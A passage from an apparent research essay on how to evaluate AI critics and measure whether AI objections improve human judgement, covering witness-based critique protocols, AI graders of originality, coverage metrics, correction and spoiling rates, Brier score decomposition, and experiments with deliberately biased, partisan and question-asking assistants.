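*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counts a critique only if it includes a witness, meaning proof of a specific error that a person can check without understanding the whole answer. The protocol does not rate the critique's quality. Suppose an answer claims that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n*. A critic could offer *n* = 40 as a witness, because 40² + 40 + 41 is 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Saying only that the proof lacks rigour would not count.

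The person or model checking the witness can spend only limited effort, and must uphold the critique, reject it or leave it unresolved. A critic can claim that the answer is wrong, that the question is defective (for instance, by showing that it has two readings with different answers), or that the answer is too obscure to check within the effort limit. In the last case, the witness is the missing step. An upheld witness shows that the answer has a real fault, but an answer with no upheld witness against it may still have faults that the critics missed.

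Marro and colleagues tested this with eight models, which wrote 352 mathematics questions and answered one another's. Other models ruled on each critique, and people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science spent about 90 hours deciding the cases where the models were not unanimous. Checking was much easier than answering. When GPT-3.5, by far the weakest model at answering, made the rulings instead of people, the ranking of the models hardly changed. With the stronger GPT-5.4 as a stand-in for the truth, the models' critiques were reliable in 88% to 96% of cases, while the share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99%.

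A critic wins under this protocol if even one serious error it reports is upheld, so it could try to win by listing dozens of guesses. The researchers allowed checkers to reject a critique for making too many claims, though they never needed to. Cooper and colleagues' rubric has no comparable rule and penalizes failed arguments mainly under correctness.

The researchers tested only mathematics and caution against using the method where errors have no such witnesses. Some objections in philosophy could be checked this way. Anyone can check that Aunt Dahlia might believe Bertie ought to marry Madeline and be mistaken, which is enough to reject the bad critique of that argument. But whether the example of the two people without legs refutes a theory of freedom depends on the checker's intuitions, and an honest checker would often have to leave the question unresolved. If evaluators drop the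 unresolved cases, as Marro and colleagues do, they may grade a critic only on its least philosophical objections.

A witness requirement also removes wrong objections, even those that would have helped. The false but useful claim about the bridge contract would never have reached the forecaster, because the critic could not have cited a clause to support it.

### When an AI grades originality

Evaluators may also want to grade how original an AI's points are, but AI graders are especially unreliable at judging this. The best evidence comes from scientific hypotheses rather than objections. In *AGENTIDEABENCH*, Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked models to propose hypotheses in 40 areas of science and had other models grade them from 1 to 10. To test the grading, they rewrote the ideas behind landmark papers in the same format. An early version of the grader gave the landmark ideas an average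 of 4.78 and the models' ideas 5.20.

Mo and colleagues found two causes. The landmark ideas were in the grader's training data, so it treated them as already known and gave them only about 5 for originality. A model's fluent recombination of existing work could get about 8 because it had no obvious precedent. The grader also rewarded detail, such as named methods and datasets, even when it only restated what scientists already knew. An AI that grades objections could make the same mistakes. It might mark down Bob's objection about infinite amounts of good because ethics textbooks mention it, and prefer an unfamiliar objection that fails.

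The researchers revised the grader over seven rounds. The final version searches for earlier papers on each idea and must base its originality score on what it finds, not on memory. When it scores precision, it considers only the new contribution, so a detailed background doesn't raise the score. With this version, landmark ideas scored 1.0 to 2.2 points above the models' average in every discipline. Seven ideas from recent award-winning papers averaged 7.71, while the best model averaged 6.33. However, the researchers revised the grader until it favoured work they already knew to be good, so these comparisons are not independent tests of it.

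Comparison with human judgement gave weaker results. On 100 pairs of computer science hypotheses, the grader agreed with the majority of human raters about which was better 77% of the time. It agreed on 96% of the 27 pairs where one hypothesis was clearly ahead, which implies about 70% agreement on the 73 closer pairs, where guessing would give 50%. In a separate test, three AI graders agreed with one another almost perfectly, but such agreement is poor evidence that they are right, because they may share biases.

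### Coverage and novelty to the user

Grading objections one at a time doesn't show what the critic left out. To find that, evaluators can measure coverage, the share of an expert's list of considerations that the AI raises. Suppose an engineer lists five threats to the bridge's opening date: late steel, the unbooked load test, winter weather, a shortage of welders and an unfinished approach road. The critic that mentioned the steel, the contract and the railings has a coverage of one in five and a precision of one in three. Another critic raises all five of the engineer's points and fifteen bad ones, so its coverage is 100% but its precision is one in four.

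Researchers often combine precision *P* and coverage *C* in a single number, *F*₁ = 2*PC*/(*P* + *C*). The critic with three points scores 0.25 and the critic with twenty scores 0.40. The long list scores higher because the formula leaves out the time the forecaster would spend on fifteen bad objections.

Measuring coverage requires deciding when two differently worded points are the same. RIET Lab, which tests models on moral arguments, uses an AI judge for this. In one of its tasks, a model reads a conclusion and the source text and has to recover the premises. The judge compares each of the model's premises with each one on a reference list and calculates precision, coverage (which the lab calls recall) and *F*₁.

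The result depends on how strict the judge is. A lenient judge could match a vague objection such as "regulatory delays are possible" with the unbooked load test, although the forecaster would learn almost nothing from it. The rubric of Cooper and colleagues handles vague points better, since it gives a critique little or no strength unless the critique identifies a specific flaw. Evaluators could use its scores to weight the expert's list. If strength multiplied by centrality came to 0.4 for the load test and 0.1 for each of the other four threats, a critic that found only the load test would cover half the list by weight, and one that found only the steel would cover an eighth.

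Expert lists are also incomplete. If the critic raises a sound point that the engineer overlooked, a simple comparison will count it as an error, so someone has to review the points that don't match. Cooper and colleagues' dataset can't replace an expert list, because 163 of its 442 positions have only one rated critique.

A critic could cover the whole list without telling the user anything new. Mo and colleagues measured originality against published papers, but an objection that is already in the literature can still be new to the user. Raters using the rubric of Cooper and colleagues ignore whether they had already thought of a critique and imagine a reader who hasn't thought of any. They lower the score only if the point is "priced in", meaning that anyone who would write the position must already know it.

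Raters found this hard to judge. One position is that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, moving households if necessary. The critique is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Perhaps anyone who proposes moving households has already considered that right and decided that equality matters more. The four overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, and this was one of only three large disagreements that remained after the long discussion.

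With a real user, evaluators can estimate how many of the AI's points are new to her. They can ask her to list every consideration she can think of before she sees the AI's, then calculate the share of the AI's valid points missing from her list. This will overstate novelty, because people don't write down everything they know. Asking her afterwards which points were new may understate it, because an objection can seem obvious once someone has made it. Evaluators could use both methods and assume the true figure probably lies between the two results.

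Neither method gives credit for a familiar point that the user has failed to apply. The forecaster may have known for weeks that the steel supplier was often late and still not have accounted for it in her 80% estimate.

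## How can the effect on a person's reasoning be measured?

To find out whether people think better after reading an objection, researchers have to compare the readers' judgements before and after, and compare those readers with people who saw something else. Grading the objection's text does not measure this effect.

In the basic experiment, researchers ask each participant for a judgement and a level of confidence, randomly assign participants to see different material, ask the same question again, and score both answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice. In 20 of them, participants decided alone, saw the advice and could then revise their decision. If researchers show the advice together with the question, they have no record of what the person would have said without it.

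Asking people for a first judgement can affect their second, for instance by making them reflect or by committing them to a position. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked participants only for their initial stance on a policy, because further questions might have started them reflecting too early. Researchers can also give an extra group only the final question and see whether its answers differ from those of people who were asked both.

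### What each group sees

In an experiment on AI critics, five groups could make an estimate for the bridge and then see the following.

| Group | What participants see after their first estimate |
|---|---|
| No AI | The question again |
| Answer | "The chance is 50%" |
| Valid objection | The steel supplier delivered late on its last two bridges |
| Wrong objection | The contract lets the builder finish ninety days late without penalty |
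| Bare doubt | "Are you sure?" |

People sometimes change an answer just because someone asks them twice, and the group without AI shows how often this happens. Comparison with the answer group shows whether objections help more than telling people what the AI thinks. The valid objection shows what a critic can achieve when it is right.

If people who see a wrong objection improve more than people who see nothing, they may have learned something by checking the claim, or they may just have realised that they should think again. A better comparison group would be people who are only asked "Are you sure?", which prompts a second look without supplying any content. If both groups have the same time and the same documents, a difference between them must come from what the objection said. Comparing wrong objections with valid ones would show how much less people improve when the critic is wrong,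 but not whether a wrong objection is better than none.

An experiment with people who believed a conspiracy theory shows why the bare-doubt group matters. In *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, some participants talked to a chatbot that asked for their reasons for the belief and their reservations about it, while others reflected on either their reasons or reservations without the chatbot. Belief fell in every group, and the differences between the groups were not significant. If the researchers had compared the chatbot only with no treatment, they might have credited the AI with an effect that people can get by reflecting alone.

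In the same experiment, reflection also weakened people's belief in ordinary claims, such as the claim that spicy food is good for the metabolism, by about as much. A critic that makes people doubt true and false claims alike will therefore look helpful if researchers test it only on false beliefs. They also need to include questions that many participants get right at first.

Li and colleagues kept time equal by giving every participant seven minutes. One group talked to a chatbot that asked questions, another wrote answers to similar questions alone, and a third watched an irrelevant video. In *Moving Beyond Review* (2026), the control group answered the AI's reflection questions in fixed text boxes, which also separated the effect of the questions from the effect of the conversation. But fixing the time can hide the benefit of a false claim that helps by making people investigate for longer.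 Researchers could repeat the experiment without a time limit and record how long people take.

The groups should also have the same beliefs about where the prompt came from. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023) found that people performed better and faster when they thought an AI was helping them, although the AI was fake and the researchers had told them to expect it to perform poorly. "Are you sure?" should therefore appear to come from the same AI as the objections. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) took a similar precaution by having the control group talk to an AI about an unrelated topic.

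Wrong objections have to match the valid ones in length and plausibility, or people may reject them for being short or silly. Researchers can write the objections in advance, ask a separate group to rate their plausibility without knowing which are wrong, and pair wrong objections with valid ones that have similar ratings. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) used prepared material. Students accepted or rejected eight AI-written suggestions for improving a text, and the researchers had decided beforehand which were sound. Unlike a live chatbot, though, a prepared objection can't respond to a participant's own reasons.

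People may also respond differently to a false objection if the critic has always been right before. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) controlled this by having an adviser argue for the correct answer on either all four or only two of the opening questions. An experiment on wrong objections should also fix the critic's track record, because an effect found with a usually reliable critic might not hold for one that is often wrong.

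### Corrections and spoilings

Suppose that a share *p* of the participants are right at first. The critic has a correction rate *c*, the share of initially wrong judgements that become right, and a spoiling rate *s*, the share of initially right judgements that become wrong. Afterwards, the people who are right consist of those who stayed right, *p*(1 − *s*), and those whom the critic corrected, (1 − *p*)*c*. Subtracting the original share *p* gives the change in accuracy:

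(1 − *p*)*c* − *ps*

If *p* is 0.6, *c* is 0.25 and *s* is 0.10, then 60 of every 100 people start out right and 40 start out wrong. The critic leads 10 of the 40 to the right answer and 6 of the 60 to a wrong one, so accuracy rises by 4 percentage points, to 64%.

The change is zero when *p* = *c*/(*c* + *s*), which is 0.71 in this example. With the same two rates, the critic would raise accuracy by 11 points among novices who are right 40% of the time and lower it by 6.5 points among experts who are right 90% of the time. Real experts may be harder to mislead, or harder to correct, so researchers should measure both rates for each group.

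The formula also applies to other kinds of help. In ChatBench, where people could take an AI's answer, the rates were 54% and 10%, which puts the break-even point at 84%. In the university classes that Tullis and Goldstone studied, the rates were 28% and 5%, which puts it at 85%. Both kinds of help would be risky for people who already get nine questions in ten right, if the rates stayed the same for them.

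An experiment's overall gain therefore depends on who takes part. The experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* was designed so that about half the judges would start with a false belief. This gives researchers enough people on each side to measure both rates, but the average gain may not apply to a population in which most people start right.

The same calculation can separate the effect of a wrong objection's content from the effect of the doubt it creates. Suppose the critic in the example raised only wrong objections, and that asking "Are you sure?" has a correction rate of 15% and a spoiling rate of 5%. With 60% of people initially right, the question alone raises accuracy by 3 points, so the content of the wrong objections adds only 1 point. That 1 point is the net of a 4-point gain and a 3-point loss, because the content corrects another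 10% of the people who were wrong and spoils another 5% of those who were right.

Researchers would need about 19,000 independent judgements per group for an 80% chance of detecting the one-point difference at the usual significance threshold. They would need only about 700 per group to detect the difference in either rate. An experiment of ordinary size could therefore find no overall effect even though the objections helped some people and misled others.

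Researchers who study AI advice already use similar rates, but most of their measures assume that the AI recommends an answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts "correct AI reliance" when someone who was wrong adopts correct advice, and "over-reliance" when someone who was right gives in to wrong advice. According to Raees and Papangelis, the scheme behind these categories, which 10 of the 22 studies used, has no label for a person who starts out wrong, hears something false from the AI and ends up right. An older scheme calls this case "appropriate reliance" because the person rejected bad advice, so it doesn't credit the AI with the correction. The correction rate includes this case because it depends only on whether the person's answers were right before and after hearing from the AI.

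Some common measures record only that people changed their answers, not whether the answers improved. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the "switch fraction", which is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's, and the "weight of advice", which is how far they move towards the AI's answer. A count of 16 switches would not show whether the critic in the example had corrected 10 people and misled 6, or the reverse.

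### When lower confidence is enough

Forecasts need a finer measure than right or wrong. Suppose the forecaster lowers her estimate that the bridge will open on time from 80% to 60%. If the bridge is late, her Brier score falls from 0.64 to 0.36, which is an improvement. If it opens on time, her score rises from 0.04 to 0.16. When the true chance of opening on time is *q*, the expected improvement is

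0.28(1 − *q*) − 0.12*q* = 0.28 − 0.4*q*

This is positive only if *q* is below 70%, the point halfway between her two forecasts.

The Brier score therefore overstates how much any critic helps overconfident people. For example, the forecaster might give each of 100 bridges an 80% chance of opening on time, when only 65 of them do. One critic tells her to be less sure, and she lowers every forecast to 65%. Another helps her see which bridges are likely to open late. She then gives 90% to 50 bridges, of which 45 open on time, and 40% to the other 50, of which 20 do.

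| Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for all | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.2500 |
| 65% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 |
| 90% for half, 40% for half | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.1650 |

Both critics improved her score, but only the second taught her anything about particular bridges. The table separates the two effects with a standard formula, which *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) explains in plain terms:

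Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Resolution is higher when the forecaster separates events that are likely to happen from those that aren't. Uncertainty depends only on how common the events are, and here it is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) applied this formula in an experiment where 300 novices judged whether images showed cancerous white blood cells. They practised with feedback, then saw an AI's predictions after making their own, and finally judged new images without the AI. The AI was right 94% of the time. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. A second group saw probabilities adjusted to match that accuracy, and a third saw only "cancerous" or "not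 cancerous".

Only the people who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, with their calibration error falling from 0.063 to 0.041. Their resolution improved slightly, but the researchers could not establish that it improved more than in the other groups. All three groups became about 3 or 4 points more accurate at classifying the cells. People seem mainly to have learned from the cautious AI to be less sure of themselves, which is a real benefit but doesn't require any insight into particular cells.

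The researchers also fitted a curve to each person's judgements, of the form

log-odds(actual) = *α* × log-odds(stated) + *β*

The log-odds of a probability *P* is the logarithm of *P*/(1 − *P*). Perfect calibration means that *α* is 1 and *β* is 0, and people whose *α* is below 1 give probabilities that are too extreme. In the group with the cautious AI, the average *α* rose from 0.29 to 0.55. Those averages imply that before people saw the AI, the cell was cancerous about two-thirds of the time when they said 90%, and afterwards about three-quarters of the time.

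Researchers could use such a curve to test whether a critic has done more than create doubt. They would fit it to the judgements made before and after the criticism, correct each set, and compare the results. If someone has only moved every estimate towards 50% by the same rule, the correction reverses the move and leaves no improvement. *Calibeating* (2022) describes a simpler correction, which replaces each stated probability with how often the events given that probability happened. If 65 of the 100 bridges given an 80% chance of opening on time did so, 80% becomes 65%. This method needs many forecasts at each probability, since a few lucky outcomes would otherwise distort the corrected figures.

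Better scores can also come from less noise. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, illustrate the difference between information and noise with a game in which people forecast whether two coin tosses will both be heads. With no clues, they should say 25%. A person who learns the result of the first toss should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. Someone who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one will make the same two forecasts, but these will be unrelated to the outcome. The expected Brier score is 0.1875 without a clue, 0.125 with the real clue and 0.25 with the irrelevant one. A wrong objection that people believe can have the same effect as the unrelated toss, because it changes their forecasts without giving them any information about the event.

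Satopää and colleagues used their model to analyse a four-year forecasting tournament run for the US intelligence community. Training, teamwork and tracking the best forecasters all improved accuracy, and in each case the largest contribution came from reducing noise. The same could be true of an AI critic. If people who use one become more accurate, researchers should check whether they learned something about the events or just became less erratic.

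### Signs of better reasoning

Mill thought people gain a better understanding by refuting false objections. Measures of accuracy don't capture this understanding, so researchers look for signs of it in what people write and do.

One method is thought listing, which Nemeth used in her injury-claim experiment and Cacioppo et al. (1997) reviewed in *Mapping Cognitive Structures and Processes Through Verbal Content*. It can show whether people considered both sides, but the coders who sort the thoughts may misread them. *Categorizing Cognitive Responses* (2005) found clear differences between how people classified their own thoughts and how independent raters did.

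The order of the questions matters too. When the political scientist Diana Mutz used thought listing in a survey about election candidates, she asked people for their preference first, so that writing down their thoughts would not change it. But people who have already stated a preference may list thoughts that justify it rather than the ones that led to it. People who have used an AI critic may also repeat its objections, so coders should count those separately from points the participants thought of themselves.

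Another measure, argument repertoire, counts the relevant reasons a person can give for their own opinion and the relevant reasons others might have for the opposite one (Cappella, Price and Nir, 2002, *Argument Repertoire as a Reliable and Valid Measure of Opinion Quality*). If the forecaster can give three reasons why the bridge will open on time and one why it won't, she scores 4. If she can give three of each after talking to the AI, she scores 6. Researchers should report the two counts separately, because she could also reach 6 by finding two more reasons for what she already believed.

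Price, Cappella and Nir used the measure in *Does Disagreement Contribute to More Deliberative Opinion?*, a survey of 1,684 Americans that examined whether political disagreement helps people understand other views. Surveys like this are hard to interpret because people with large repertoires also tend to be older, more educated and more interested in politics, according to *Argument repertoire*, a page on the measure. Random assignment removes that problem, but the measure can still credit reasons that are relevant but false. Someone who believed the claim about the ninety-day clause could earn a point for it.

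Integrative complexity measures how people relate their reasons to one another. Raters score a text from 1 to 7. A text gets 1 if it recognises only one way of seeing the issue, about 3 if it recognises several without connecting them, and more if it connects them. "The builder is reliable, so the bridge will open on time" would score low. "The builder is reliable, but that only helps if the engineer can do the load test by May" would score higher, because it explains how one consideration depends on the other. A higher score doesn't always mean better reasoning, because a complex argument can be wrong and some questions have simple answers.

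An AI can change how people discuss a question without much changing what they decide. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025) added AI teammates to discussions of how a self-driving car should choose whom to protect. The AIs changed how people argued, but people's final decisions depended mostly on their initial positions, and their written justifications became only slightly more complex. The researchers would have found almost no effect if they had recorded only the decisions, and might have overestimated how much the AI changed people's conclusions if they had analysed only the discussions.

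Researchers can also look at what people do. Parsons (2026), in *Judging How to Think with AI as a Tool for Thought*, notes that two memos can look equally good even if one writer accepted the AI's draft and the other questioned it. He suggests examining prompt histories and successive versions of a document for signs of judgement, such as drafting before asking the AI, requesting sources, or revising every passage that depended on a changed assumption. In the bridge example, records showing that the forecaster opened the contract and then called the site would be better evidence than her own account that she checked the objection, but researchers could not tell from them how carefully she read the contract.

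### After the AI is gone

People may do better while using an AI but worse after it is taken away. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems and let some of them use an AI that already had the solutions. They then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone.

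Liu and colleagues identified a flaw in that comparison. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass by copying from the AI. More of the weaker participants therefore remained in that group. The final analysis included 185 of the 191 people in the AI group and only 120 of the 163 in the other.

A second experiment excluded people based on a test taken before anyone used the AI. It also gave the control group a sidebar with solutions everyone had already seen, and removed it when the other group lost the AI, so both groups had the same interruption. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6 but remained significant. Anyone testing an AI critic should likewise decide whom to exclude using only information from before the critic appears.

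In the second experiment, participants who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification and 77% for the control group. This might suggest that considerations do less harm than answers, but people chose how to use the AI, and more motivated participants may have been more likely to ask for hints. To test this properly, researchers would have to randomly assign people to an AI that gives only answers or one that gives only hints.

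A natural final test of an AI critic is to remove it, give people a new plan and ask them to find the flaws themselves. Evaluators could grade their objections with a rubric like that of Cooper and colleagues. An earlier wrong objection from the AI might help people on this test by teaching them what kinds of claims to check, even if it didn't improve their original judgement.

A smaller step is to ask a different question on the same subject. In one version of the experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people read a debate about 1970s US policy on supersonic aircraft and then answered a question about an accident in 2000. They couldn't answer correctly just by adopting the answer one side had defended.

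Most of these tests take place within minutes of a person using the AI, so they can't show whether any effect lasts. *Moving Beyond Review* included a delayed test, in which students wrote another reflection on an experience at work. Illingworth and Austin (2026) note in *AI Changes the Learner. But Do We Know How?* that no study has yet shown a durable change in a learner's judgement. Austin also doubts that asking an AI to argue against you offers much protection. If the AI supplies the answer, the objection and the reply, the learner can remain a spectator. An experiment could test this by comparing people who have to answer the objection themselves with people who read the AI's reply to it.

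### When nobody knows the answer

On questions without an answer key, such as whether Alice should accept utilitarianism, researchers can ask experts to grade what people write before and after they hear from the AI. The experts should read the texts in random order, without knowing which were written first or which group each writer was in.

Keeping the experts blind to each writer's group may be difficult. A final answer may mention the AI's objection or copy its phrasing, and experts can often recognise AI writing. Participants should therefore write their final answer without the conversation in front of them. Researchers can also ask the experts to guess each writer's group. If the guesses are much better than chance, the grades may reflect writing style or the experts' opinion of AI. Experts may also favour conclusions they share, so the panel should include people who disagree about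 the question.

A narrower approach is to test whether the person has dealt with the objections. Experts could grade how strong the same critiques are against the earlier and later versions of the person's position. Alice could answer Bob's objection, for example, by limiting her claim to finite cases. But she could avoid every objection by making her position vague or trivial, so the experts would also need to grade how much she still claims.

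For discussions, researchers can use the Discourse Quality Index. *Measuring Political Deliberation*, by Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, bases the index on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of good public argument. Li and colleagues adapted it to online chat in a version with seven parts, including how well people justify their claims, whether they respect counterarguments and whether they try to build agreement. They had a language model score each relevant message three times and checked a random sample of 108 messages by hand. A high score means that a discussion followed certain rules of good argument, but a polite and well-justified message can still be false.

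Researchers can sometimes ask for forecasts of events whose outcomes will become known, such as elections or whether a bridge opens on time, and score them later. Because luck affects each outcome, they need many forecasts. For example, suppose every bridge has a 60% chance of opening on time, and people lower their forecasts from 80% to 60%. Researchers would need about 100 independent bridges for the expected improvement in score to be twice its standard error.

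Questions in ethics, unlike forecasts, can't be settled by waiting. An AI critic that improves forecasts may also help people reason about morality, but that is an assumption. One important difference is that a forecaster can look up many of the facts an objection mentions, while someone considering an objection to utilitarianism often has nothing to look up.

### Why users' opinions are weak evidence

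The easiest way to measure this is to ask people whether the AI helped. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they examined collected opinions, such as ratings of trust, usefulness or mental effort. They conclude that such ratings do not show whether people relied on the AI when they should have. For example, a person may trust a system because it agrees with them.

A critic may have the opposite problem, because good objections can be unpleasant to hear and tiring to answer. In some of the management experiments, the groups that argued made better decisions but were less satisfied. Expectations can also distort ratings. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) tested this by telling people that an AI was adjusting a task's difficulty to suit them, although the difficulty never changed.

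Even a careful, honest user doesn't know what she would have concluded without the AI. The forecaster might credit the critic with leading her to the load-test clause when she would have read the contract that afternoon anyway. Or she might call the claim about the ninety days useless because it was false, and forget that she found the clause while checking it. Her ratings are better evidence of whether she will keep using the critic than of how it affected her reasoning. Continued use also matters, because the critic can't help her if she has switched it off.

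## Do people judge better after an AI disagrees with them?

Experiments pairing one person with one AI have found that the AI's disagreement can improve a bad judgement but also worsen a good one. The clearest evidence comes from forecasting, where judgements can eventually be checked against what happened. Experiments on learning and everyday decisions have had more mixed results, and people sometimes ignored the AI's disagreement when they were free to.

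### Arguing with forecasters

The most direct test is *Conversing with a disagreeing LLM improves people’s inaccurate predictions*, which reports two experiments with 807 adults and 4,564 predictions. Participants estimated how likely an event was, explained their reasoning to a language model and then gave a final estimate. The model supported some participants' reasoning and criticised that of others. For the second experiment, the researchers added an incentive and registered their plan in advance.

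Among people whose first forecast was wrong, those who had talked to the critical model ended up more accurate than those who had talked to the supportive one, mainly because they more often moved their forecasts towards what happened. Talking to a model made first forecasts that were already accurate less accurate.

The break-even formula therefore implies that whether such a critic is worth using depends on how often its users are right to begin with. If it leads the bridge forecaster to lower every 80% forecast to 60%, her average Brier score improves only when fewer than 70% of those bridges open on time. If 80% of them do, she was already well calibrated and does better without the critic.

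The improvement in wrong forecasts is only weak evidence that the AI's objections carried information. An AI that argues against whatever the user thinks will push in the right direction every time the user is wrong, even if it has no information about the event and all its objections are false. The same pattern would appear if criticism just made people move every forecast towards 50%. An improvement in resolution across all the forecasts would be better evidence.

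The choice of comparison group also matters, because a supportive AI can make people's forecasts worse. Suppose it leads people to raise their forecasts from 80% to 90%, while the critical AI leads them to lower theirs to 60%. When the bridge is late, the first group scores 0.81 and the second 0.36. The difference is 0.45, but 0.17 of that is harm done by the supportive AI. Researchers would need a group without any AI to separate the two effects.

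The study recommends adjusting the AI's responses to how accurate the user's first prediction is likely to be. Nobody knows how accurate a single forecast is when the user makes it, but a system could estimate its likely accuracy from her record. If her 80% forecasts come true only 60% of the time for bridges but 85% of the time for elections, the AI should challenge her forecasts about bridges.

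### A deliberately bad adviser

An AI set to disagree may raise good objections as well as bad ones. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing bad advice in *AI-Augmented Predictions* by building an assistant meant to reason poorly. In November 2023 they asked 991 adults to predict six numbers for December or the end of the year, such as how many refugees and migrants would cross the Mediterranean to Europe.

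Two groups could consult assistants built on GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the leading models. The researchers told the careful assistant to follow the habits of "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records, by starting from base rates (how often similar events had happened before), weighing the evidence on both sides and stating its uncertainty. They told the biased assistant to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group used an older, weaker model that the researchers had told not to make forecasts.

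When the researchers asked the biased assistant the six questions directly, all its answers were too high, by 13% to 471%. The careful assistant was closer on every question, with errors of 4% to 55%. Yet people who used either assistant forecast more accurately than the control group. The errors below are divided by the spread of the control group's errors on each question, and lower is better.

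| | Control | Careful assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average person, without the bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Group median, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Group median, without the bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

In the planned analysis, the careful assistant reduced people's average error by 24% and the biased one by 28%, a difference small enough to be chance. But one question had a large effect on this result. It asked for the total computing power of the bitcoin network, and some people may have entered something like the price of a bitcoin instead. The biased assistant's users did better on it largely because they entered much higher numbers. Without that question, the careful assistant reduced error by 41% and the biased one by 29%, a statistically significant difference.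 Schoenegger and colleagues had a plausible reason for dropping the question, but they did so only after seeing the data, so the second result needs replication.

Under either analysis, people with the biased assistant forecast more accurately than people whose chatbot wouldn't forecast. This doesn't show that bad considerations improved anyone's thinking, because the assistant also gave its users numbers. Users could enter any number, so an estimate several times too high might still be closer to the truth than an uninformed guess. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest another explanation, that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model led people to deliberate more. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the control group's model was weaker, gave no numbers and did not discuss the future. The experiment also had no group working without AI, so it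 can't show whether the biased assistant was better than no assistant.

The comparison between the two assistants is cleaner because both ran on the same model and differed only in their instructions. Excluding the bitcoin question, people improved about 70% as much with the biased assistant as with the careful one, but the results varied a lot by question. On the number of migrants, the biased assistant barely helped. Its users had an error of 0.68, compared with 0.71 in the control group and 0.34 with the careful assistant.

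Users of the biased assistant had the smallest error when forecasting the number of commercial flights in operation worldwide, 0.03 compared with 0.15 for users of the careful assistant. This is odd, because the biased assistant's own forecast was 46% too high and the careful assistant's was only 4% too low. Perhaps some people checked the biased assistant's number because it looked wrong, in which case a wrong consideration did help them. It might be possible to tell from the conversations, but not from the scores.

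The biased assistant also seems to have led its users to make similar errors. Without the bitcoin question, they were individually more accurate than the control group, but their median forecast was almost twice as far off as the control group's. The control group's errors probably fell in both directions and partly cancelled out, while an assistant that always aimed too high pushed everyone the same way. Barrera-Lemarchand and Navajas found the reverse when they gave people misleading numbers in opposite directions, which made individuals less accurate and the crowd more accurate. The evidence for shared errors is weak, though, since the biased assistant's group had the best median when the bitcoin question was included.

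### Partisan assistants

*Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* reports randomised trials in which 2,500 participants evaluated information with the help of versions of GPT-4o, some politically partisan and others neutral. People performed better, engaged more and were less biased in their evaluations with a partisan assistant than with a neutral one. These benefits were larger when the assistant's views opposed the participant's.

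These trials do not isolate the effect of wrong content either. A partisan assistant can say true things, and an assistant from the other side may raise facts its user would rather ignore. The partisan assistants also increased engagement, so their users may have done better because they paid more attention, whatever the assistant argued. To separate the effects of content and attention, researchers could grade arguments as valid or invalid in advance, have partisan assistants make each kind, and compare the results with those of a neutral assistant that held users' attention equally well.

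Participants underrated the partisan assistants and overrated the neutral ones, so developers who chose between the designs by asking users which was more helpful might choose the worse one. When participants used two AIs at once, with biases on either side of their own position, the gap closed between how they judged the assistants and how well they performed with them.

### Giving answers or asking questions

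In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural science to policy, compared an AI that gave answers with one that asked questions. In its trial, 3,793 adults in the United Kingdom and the United States worked through scenarios designed to bring out well-known biases. One group had no AI, and another could click to consult one. The other two groups had to send the AI at least one message before deciding. In one of these, the AI was free to give its best guess, while in the other, the researchers told it to withhold answers and ask questions like "What are we assuming is true here from the start?"

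In the sunk-cost scenario, participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then learned that the library was offering a better one for free. Some had already paid a non-refundable $300, and others $30. The money was gone either way, so it should not have affected the choice. In the outcome-bias scenario, a taxi driver had taken the route that was more reliable on average, and either arrived on time or got stuck behind a truck. The third scenario offered magazine subscriptions, sometimes with a "decoy", a print-only subscription at the same price as print and online together. The figures below show how many percentage points each irrelevant detail moved people's choices.

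| Effect of the irrelevant detail | No AI | AI gives answers | AI asks questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost: more people keep the hotel | 29 | 16 | 24 |
| Outcome bias: more people switch to the worse route | 32 | 10 | 25 |
| Decoy: fewer people choose the cheap subscription | 10 | 30 | 17 |

The AI that gave answers significantly reduced the first two biases and enlarged the decoy effect. It also greatly reduced anchoring. When BIT asked people to guess how many babies are born in the United States each day, first mentioning 50,000 rather than 100 raised the median guess by about 24,000 without AI and by about 2,000 with this AI. The question-asking AI did not significantly change any of these four biases.

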